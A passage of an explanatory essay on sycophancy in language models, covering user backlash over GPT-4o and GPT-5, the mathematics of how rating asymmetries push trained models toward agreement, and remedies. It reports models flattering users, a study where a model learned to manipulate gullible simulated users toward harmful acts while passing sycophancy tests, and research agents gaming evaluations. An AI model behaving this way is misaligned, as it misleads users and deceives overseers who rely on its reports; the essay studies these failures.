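Three months later, OpenAI faced almost the opposite complaint. It launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as its "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet" (Sternlicht, 2025, *Here's everything in GPT-5 that's new and different*). A Reddit forum about ChatGPT filled with complaints almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Many users found the answers shorter and less engaging.

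OpenAI responded on 15 August by announcing that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes the announcement, which promised small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", but no flattery. OpenAI said its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy compared with the previous version of GPT-5. Chief executive Sam Altman also promised users more control over ChatGPT's style.

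These complaints were about the formality and length of GPT-5's replies, not about it telling people they were wrong, so they are evidence of a penalty for coldness rather than disagreement. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) also lists complaints about slower replies and tighter limits on use, and Platformer reports anger that OpenAI was forcing everyone to switch. People who had grown used to GPT-4o may also have found an ordinary tone cold by comparison.

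Making GPT-5 warmer risked making it flattering, because saying "Good question" after every question, rather than only after good ones, is flattery. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that this change also drew a backlash. One user in the Reddit posts that Noshin and colleagues collected wanted the model to skip such openings and "just answer the damn question directly". Another, who had health anxiety, complained that ChatGPT 5 agreed with everything.

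Complaints like these are an unreliable record of how a model behaved. One person in the same collection remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and thought it became too agreeable only after May, even though OpenAI withdrew an update in April because it was sycophantic.

### What has changed since

In a study published in October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, messages designed to tempt them into agreeing when they shouldn't. The share of replies in which a model wrongly agreed ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Some developers have evidently found ways to resist whatever pressure human ratings create.

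The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. In the preference datasets, raters also favored validating replies most when users seemed closed to disagreement. The models may have learned this pattern from raters' choices, or from ordinary writing, where people often avoid arguing with someone who won't listen.

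Memory can also convey a user's wishes to an assistant, without any new training. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before her message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, though by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus.

The two episodes at OpenAI suggest that users punish both flattery and coldness, but not always through the same channels. A user notices a cold reply as soon as she reads it, so she can record her annoyance with a thumbs-down. Flattery often pleases her at first, and she may come to resent it only after many conversations or trying a competitor. By then she is more likely to complain on a forum, tell the assistant to be more critical, or leave. If a developer trains on thumbs but deals with public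 complaints only when they become embarrassing, training will constantly push the assistant toward agreement, with only occasional pressure against it.

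## How an asymmetry in ratings changes a trained model

The fifth premise, that training turns people's ratings into behaviour, is mathematically true, but agreement becomes more common only where agreeing replies earn higher rewards than critical ones. A minority who strongly dislike criticism can create that gap when people score replies one at a time, even if most people welcome criticism. If people only choose between two replies, the strength of their dislike may not affect the model.

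### What training does to the odds

Shapira and colleagues start from the usual mathematical description of training on human preferences, which balances a high reward against staying close to how the model wrote before. If x is the user's message and y is a possible reply, the best balance is

P_after(y | x) = P_before(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z

P_before and P_after are the chances that the model writes reply y to message x before and after training, and r(x, y) is the reward for that reply. The number e is about 2.718. β (beta) is the strength of training, so a larger β lets the model move further in pursuit of reward. Z is whatever number makes the chances add up to 1. (Some papers define β the other way round, so that a larger value means weaker training.)

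Suppose there are only two possible replies, one that agrees and one that criticises. Dividing one chance by the other removes Z and leaves a simple rule:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

The gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for criticising. If the gap is zero, training doesn't change the odds that the model agrees rather than criticises. If it is positive, stronger training makes the model agree more. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the rule shows which way the rewards push the model.

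### A worked example with scores

Suppose many users submit plans like the one for meal boxes. A share p of them like the reply that mentions the $4 loss and score it +1. The rest dislike it and score it −L, where L is how strongly they mark it down. Praise is pleasant but forgettable, and earns a steady 0.2 from everyone. The average reward for criticism is then

p − (1 − p) × L

Criticism beats praise if this is more than 0.2, which happens when

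p > (0.2 + L) / (1 + L)

Criticism needs the approval of more than 60% of users if a dislike counts as much as a like (L = 1), and more than 73% if a dislike counts double (L = 2).

Now suppose 65% of users like the criticism, β is 4, and the model praised 30% of such plans before training.

| | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for criticism | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Gap in favour of praise | −0.10 | 0.25 |
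| Training multiplies the odds of praise by | 0.67 | 2.72 |
| Share of plans praised after training | 22% | 54% |

In both columns, nearly two-thirds of users prefer the critical reply. The columns differ only in how harshly the remaining users score it, and that difference is enough to reverse the effect of training.

Other reward signals can reverse this gap. Suppose a separate signal for accuracy adds 0.3 to the critical reply. With L = 2, the gap falls from 0.25 to −0.05, and the model praises 26% of the plans. If the developer halves the weight of the accuracy signal, the share praised rises to 39%, even though users' ratings haven't changed. This is roughly what OpenAI believes happened in the GPT-4o update, when new signals weakened the one that had been limiting sycophancy.

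### When the model can tell who wants praise

The example assumes the model can't tell which users will resent criticism, but the rule applies to each message separately, and a message may contain clues. If the clues were perfect, even with L = 1 the model would praise 98% of plans from users who dislike criticism and 2% of plans from users who like it. Overall it would praise about 35% of plans instead of 22%, and nearly all the flattery would go to people who react badly to being corrected.

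*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme version of this. The researchers trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by another language model. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users rewarded the model for supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs or stealing. Their background notes included hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

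The simulated users may have been easier to tell apart than real people are. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to manipulate the minority of users who don't reward honesty, even when most users do. A company could miss the problem because the manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy than they had before training.

### Votes that leave out strength of feeling

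Suppose the same users see both replies and vote for one. The 65% who like the criticism choose it, and the other 35% choose the praise. The result is the same whether L is 1, 2 or 50, because a vote doesn't record how strongly anyone feels.

Reward models usually learn from votes through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

chance of choosing reply A over reply B = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

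Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, as it did in the analysis by Sharma and colleagues. A vote of 65 to 35 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.62 in favour of criticism. With β = 1, training would reduce praise from 30% to 19%, however much the minority hated the criticism. (Rewards learned from votes have different units from the scores above, so the same β doesn't mean the same strength of training.)

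This protection depends on people voting consistently, and they often don't. Suppose each user votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, usually picking the reply she likes more but sometimes picking the other. Users who like the criticism then choose it 69% of the time. Users who dislike it choose it 23% of the time if L = 1, but only 10% of the time if L = 2. Criticism therefore wins 53% of all votes if L = 1 and 48% if L = 2. Strength of feeling affects the result again because people who hate criticism rarely vote for it by accident.

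*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many times researchers would have to repeat a comparison with the same user and task to recover how much people like each model on average. It builds on a finding by Gölz and colleagues that Bradley-Terry training can miss the option people like most on average when users differ. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves more broadly that no training method can always find the model people would like best if it learns only which reply they prefer. This is because votes don't show how people would trade a better answer to one question against a worse answer to another.

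Not knowing how strongly users feel may sometimes help reduce sycophancy, although both papers treat this missing information as a defect, and for most purposes it is. A developer who switched from votes to detailed scores would learn more about what users feel, including how much they resent bad news. If the user's annoyance about the $4 is a poor guide to whether the reply was good for her, a method that ignores how annoyed she was could train a more honest assistant.

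### When agreement earns the higher reward

Real models can write thousands of different replies, some agreeing and some correcting, and each has its own reward. Shapira and colleagues extend the rule to this case with a theorem about covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × r)) / Z

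The covariance (Cov) is taken over the replies the model would have written before training. Sycophancy increases exactly when replies that agree also tend to have high values of e^(β × r). This kind of training will not amplify sycophancy if the model's replies do not already contain it or if the reward does not favour it.

Because A is only ever 0 or 1, the formula can be written another way:

change = share agreeing before × share correcting before × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

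M₁ is the average of e^(β × r) among agreeing replies, and M₀ is the same average among correcting ones. The first two terms explain why the reward gap does little harm to a model that rarely endorses mistakes. In the example with L = 2, the rate of praise started at 30% and rose by 24 percentage points. From a starting rate of 1%, the same reward gap would raise it by less than two points.

M₁ and M₀ also give extra weight to the best replies of each kind, and this effect grows with β. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the remaining one in ten are excellent and score 3. The average correction scores only 0.3, so weak training (β = 0.5) favours agreement, raising its share of replies from 30% to 34%. Strong training (β = 2) gives so much weight to the excellent corrections that agreement falls to 7%. Strong training can therefore favour honesty if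 the model sometimes writes a very good correction, or sycophancy if it sometimes writes very appealing flattery.

### From votes to rewards

For weak training, what matters is whether the average agreeing reply earns more than the average correction. Shapira and colleagues trace this back to the votes. Take any pair made up of one agreeing reply and one correction, and let P be the share of raters who choose the agreeing one. The log-odds of the vote are

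ln(P / (1 − P))

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is zero for an even split, positive if agreement wins and negative if correction wins. It grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average of the log-odds over all such pairs equals the average reward gap. If it is positive, weak training makes the model more sycophantic.

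The average can be positive even if correction wins nearly every pair. Suppose raters favour correction by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, and favour agreement by 95 to 5 in the tenth. Measured toward agreement, the log-odds are about −0.20 for each of the nine pairs and +2.94 for the tenth. The average is

0.9 × (−0.20) + 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ +0.11

so the reward leans toward agreement. One lopsided vote has outweighed nine narrow ones.

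The vote in this example is lopsided because nearly all the raters agree, however strongly they feel. A pair counts heavily in training if everyone slightly prefers flattery, but it counts as only a narrow win for honesty if 45% of raters are furious about the correction. A penalty for disagreement is therefore most dangerous in this kind of training when nearly everyone shares it, for instance when a correction is clumsy or brings news that nobody wants.

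The result assumes unlimited votes and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. It also assumes that the votes follow the Bradley-Terry pattern or a similar one. Under Bradley-Terry, if reply A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A must beat C by four to one. Real votes may not be this consistent. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four replies in which the average log-odds are about +0.32 but the learned reward gap is about −0.07, so votes that lean toward agreement produce a reward that leans toward correction. They also prove that the reward leans the same way as the votes when the lean in the votes is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

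### How often rewards lean toward agreement

To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the user's position and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

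The agreeing replies had a higher average score than the corrections on the 30–40% of prompts mentioned in the first section, and a lower one on the rest. The share of prompts where agreement scored higher was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was about the same for all three reward models tested, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

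The researchers then tested whether these scores predicted behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

Training can increase sycophancy overall even if the reward favors agreement on only a minority of prompts, as long as the reward gaps on those prompts are larger. Suppose agreement earns 0.5 more reward than disagreement on 35% of prompts and 0.2 less on the rest. With β = 4 and a starting agreement rate of 30%, the overall rate rises to about 37%. In the experiment, a model already trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the model it started from.

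The 30–40% figure is a rough guide at best. The agreeing and correcting replies were written under different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models could have been responding to an encouraging style. The reward models were small and public, while large companies use bigger, private ones. The test questions were mostly about facts, and none asked for an opinion on something the user had made, where the penalty for criticism might be larger.

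### Where a penalty stops and a bonus doesn't

So far the model could only agree or disagree. A model can also stay neutral, and with that option, a penalty for disagreement has a different effect from a bonus for agreement.

Suppose that, before training, a model challenges the user in 40% of its replies, stays neutral in 40% and flatters the user in 20%. A neutral reply earns 0. In each row of the table, flattery earns 0.5 more than a challenge, and β is 4. The rows differ only in how much of that 0.5 is a penalty for challenging and how much is a bonus for flattery.

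| Source of the half-point gap | Challenging | Neutral | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Penalty only (challenge −0.5, flattery 0) | 8% | 61% | 31% |
| Half of each (challenge −0.25, flattery +0.25) | 13% | 37% | 50% |
| Bonus only (challenge 0, flattery +0.5) | 18% | 18% | 65% |

With only a penalty for challenging people, the model mostly stops doing so. Flattering and neutral replies both become more common, but the penalty doesn't favour either, so there are still two neutral replies for every flattering one. Flattery therefore can't exceed a third of replies, however strong the training. With only a bonus for flattery, stronger training pushes its share toward 100%.

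The two assistants would fail the user with the meal-box plan in different ways. The one trained on a pure penalty might summarise her plan without mentioning that it loses $4 per box, while the one trained on a bonus would tell her that the plan was excellent. The gap between flattery and criticism is half a point in both cases, so the disputed neutral point matters to developers as well as psychologists.

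In Meta's heart-emoji experiment, the signal was almost purely a bonus, since a reply that annoyed people scored no lower than a dull one. Han and colleagues combined this signal with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested it at two weights. The lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and reduced the helpfulness score by 4%. The higher weight produced the 28% rise in hearts and reduced the helpfulness score by 16%.

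The model's replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues also found that their heart predictor seemed poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. They didn't measure whether the model agreed with people's mistakes more often. But the result partly fits the table's last row, because a reward with no penalty kept pushing the model beyond a pleasant tone, until it said goodbye before people had finished talking.

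### Weighting likes and dislikes separately

Developers can also decide how much a dislike should count. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that learns from individual replies marked good or bad, such as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, instead of from pairs of replies. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. In experiments with gambles, the typical person weighed a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

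KTO gives each reply a value:

value of a liked reply = w_like × σ(k × (s − z))

value of a disliked reply = w_dislike × σ(k × (z − s))

The score s measures how much more likely the model is to write this reply than it was before training. The reference point z measures how much the model has changed overall, and k controls how quickly the value levels off. Training raises s for liked replies and lowers it for disliked ones. The weights w_like and w_dislike set how much each kind of rating counts.

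The earlier example works almost the same way here, with the weight on dislikes in place of L. Suppose 20% of users give praise a thumbs-up and the rest don't rate it, while 65% give criticism a thumbs-up and 35% a thumbs-down. At the start of training, KTO raises or lowers the probability of each kind of reply according to its weighted likes minus its weighted dislikes. With w_like set to 1, that difference is 0.2 for praise and 0.65 − 0.35 × w_dislike for criticism. A thumbs-down is the same whether the user was irritated or furious, so any extra weight on it comes from the developer.

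By default, KTO sets both weights to 1, and training favors criticism. But Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights when one kind of rating is more common, so that all the likes together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as all the dislikes together. In the example, a thousand replies from a model that praises 30% of plans would produce 515 likes and 245 dislikes. To follow the recommendation, the developer would have to give each dislike the weight of 1.4 to 2.1 likes. Training starts to favor praise when a dislike weighs about as much as 1.3 likes, so a developer who was only trying to balance the data would make the model more flattering.

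These numbers are invented, and the recommendation comes from tests of general ability, not of sycophancy. Ethayarajh and colleagues found no general benefit in copying people's aversion to losses. In one experiment, making each dislike count twice as much as a like reduced a model's score on difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 30.5%. They suggest giving dislikes more weight where avoiding bad output matters most, as in preventing toxic language. A developer who did this with ordinary thumbs ratings would also give more weight to dislikes from users who didn't like being corrected.

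### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount whenever a reply agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

As before, A is 1 if the reply agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and the correction applies only to messages that contain a false belief. They also work out the smallest λ (lambda) that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

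λ = ln(M₁ / M₀) / β

or zero if this is negative. In the meal-box example with L = 2, λ is 0.25, exactly the size of the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop the increase, this one changes the trained model least. But it only prevents training from making things worse. The model would still praise 30% of the plans, as it did at the start, and a developer who wanted less would need a larger penalty.

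Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar correction in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, telling it in some cases that the user liked the poem and in others that the user disliked it. For each request, they generated up to 32 replies and picked the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward and less under the corrected one.

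Papadatos and Freedman tested only selection among finished replies, not training, and training would give a model far more opportunity to learn flattery that the probe misses. They also note that probes can be unreliable. Even so, at least one company has used a broadly similar penalty in a product. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training.

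The difficulty is detecting when the user is wrong. If the detector flags a true belief as false, the penalty trains the model to contradict people who are right. If a model correctly agrees with such users 90% of the time, a mistaken penalty of 0.25 with β = 4 would reduce this to 77%. Facts are relatively easy to check, but judging whether the user's plan deserved praise would require knowledge of the economics of meal boxes. The detector would also have to identify implicit endorsement, such as a reply that helps her plan the launch without mentioning the loss.

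### Changing who judges

A developer could instead collect ratings from people who didn't write the prompts. In the example, this helps if strangers are more willing than users to approve of criticism. If 75% of them liked the reply that mentions the $4, that reply would score higher even with dislikes counting double. The evidence on whether strangers are more willing is indirect, as the comparison of public datasets in the previous section showed. Nobody has yet trained two models on the same replies while changing only the raters.

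Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest checking the balance of the data before training. Adding examples in which users were wrong and raters preferred the correction, or giving those examples more weight, could offset the many examples that reward agreeing with users who were right. This would be cheaper than hiring new raters, but someone would still have to determine which users were wrong.

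Another option is to replace people's ratings with written principles that a language model applies as a judge. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for this approach, since a judge that follows a rule needn't share the raters' biases. A rule can require replies to correct false beliefs, but it can also reward replies that leave them uncorrected, as the criteria for social harmony did.

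The training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, described in the previous section, gives some idea of how much the judge's criteria matter. Training with a neutral judge produced inappropriate agreement in 37.9% of test cases. Criteria that favoured values such as supportiveness raised this by two percentage points on average, and criteria that favoured the opposite values lowered it by one.

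The difference between the two groups grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further. It was largest for supportiveness, at six points. The average probably overstates the effect of typical principles, since 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. In this experiment, badly written principles did modest harm, and principles that discouraged agreeable values brought only a modest improvement.

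### Training without ratings

A developer can also train directly against sycophancy, without asking anyone which reply they like. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to do this, working in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them on a small model and shared their results. The researchers repeated this for ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy.

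For sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used the model's own non-sycophantic answers as training examples. One recipe that an agent recorded pairs a neutral prompt with one that pressures the model to agree, then trains the model to answer the pressured prompt as an unmodified copy answers the neutral one. The user who calls her plan brilliant should then get the same assessment as someone who pastes it in without comment. The training doesn't use anyone's feelings about the assessment, so neither a penalty nor a bonus can affect the result. But the model learns only to ignore the user's opinion, so it will still miss the $4 if it would have missed it without the pressure.

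For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents hadn't seen. The best methods did better than experienced human researchers' ideas on all seven failures the researchers had addressed, although the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas. But in two runs of the full system for which Chen and colleagues give figures, the best methods for reducing sycophancy closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

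Despite the improvements, all ten final models became worse at following detailed instructions. None of the drops was large enough to fail the researchers' check, but that check could miss a drop of about ten points. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. One planned to imitate a sycophancy test in its training data and considered how to justify this to the reviewer. The researchers excluded these attempts.

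In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which received Anthropic's full alignment training. So a fairly small amount of targeted data can achieve much of what full alignment training does, at least on the failures the audit measures.

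Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If a company removed sycophancy this way and then trained on user ratings, the model would become more sycophantic again, though from a lower starting point. In the meal-box example with L = 2, a model that praised only 5% of unsound plans would praise about 13% after training on ratings, while one that started at 30% would rise to 54%. Each further round of training on the same ratings would multiply the odds of praising an unsound plan again, so the company would have to correct the ratings or keep removing the sycophancy.
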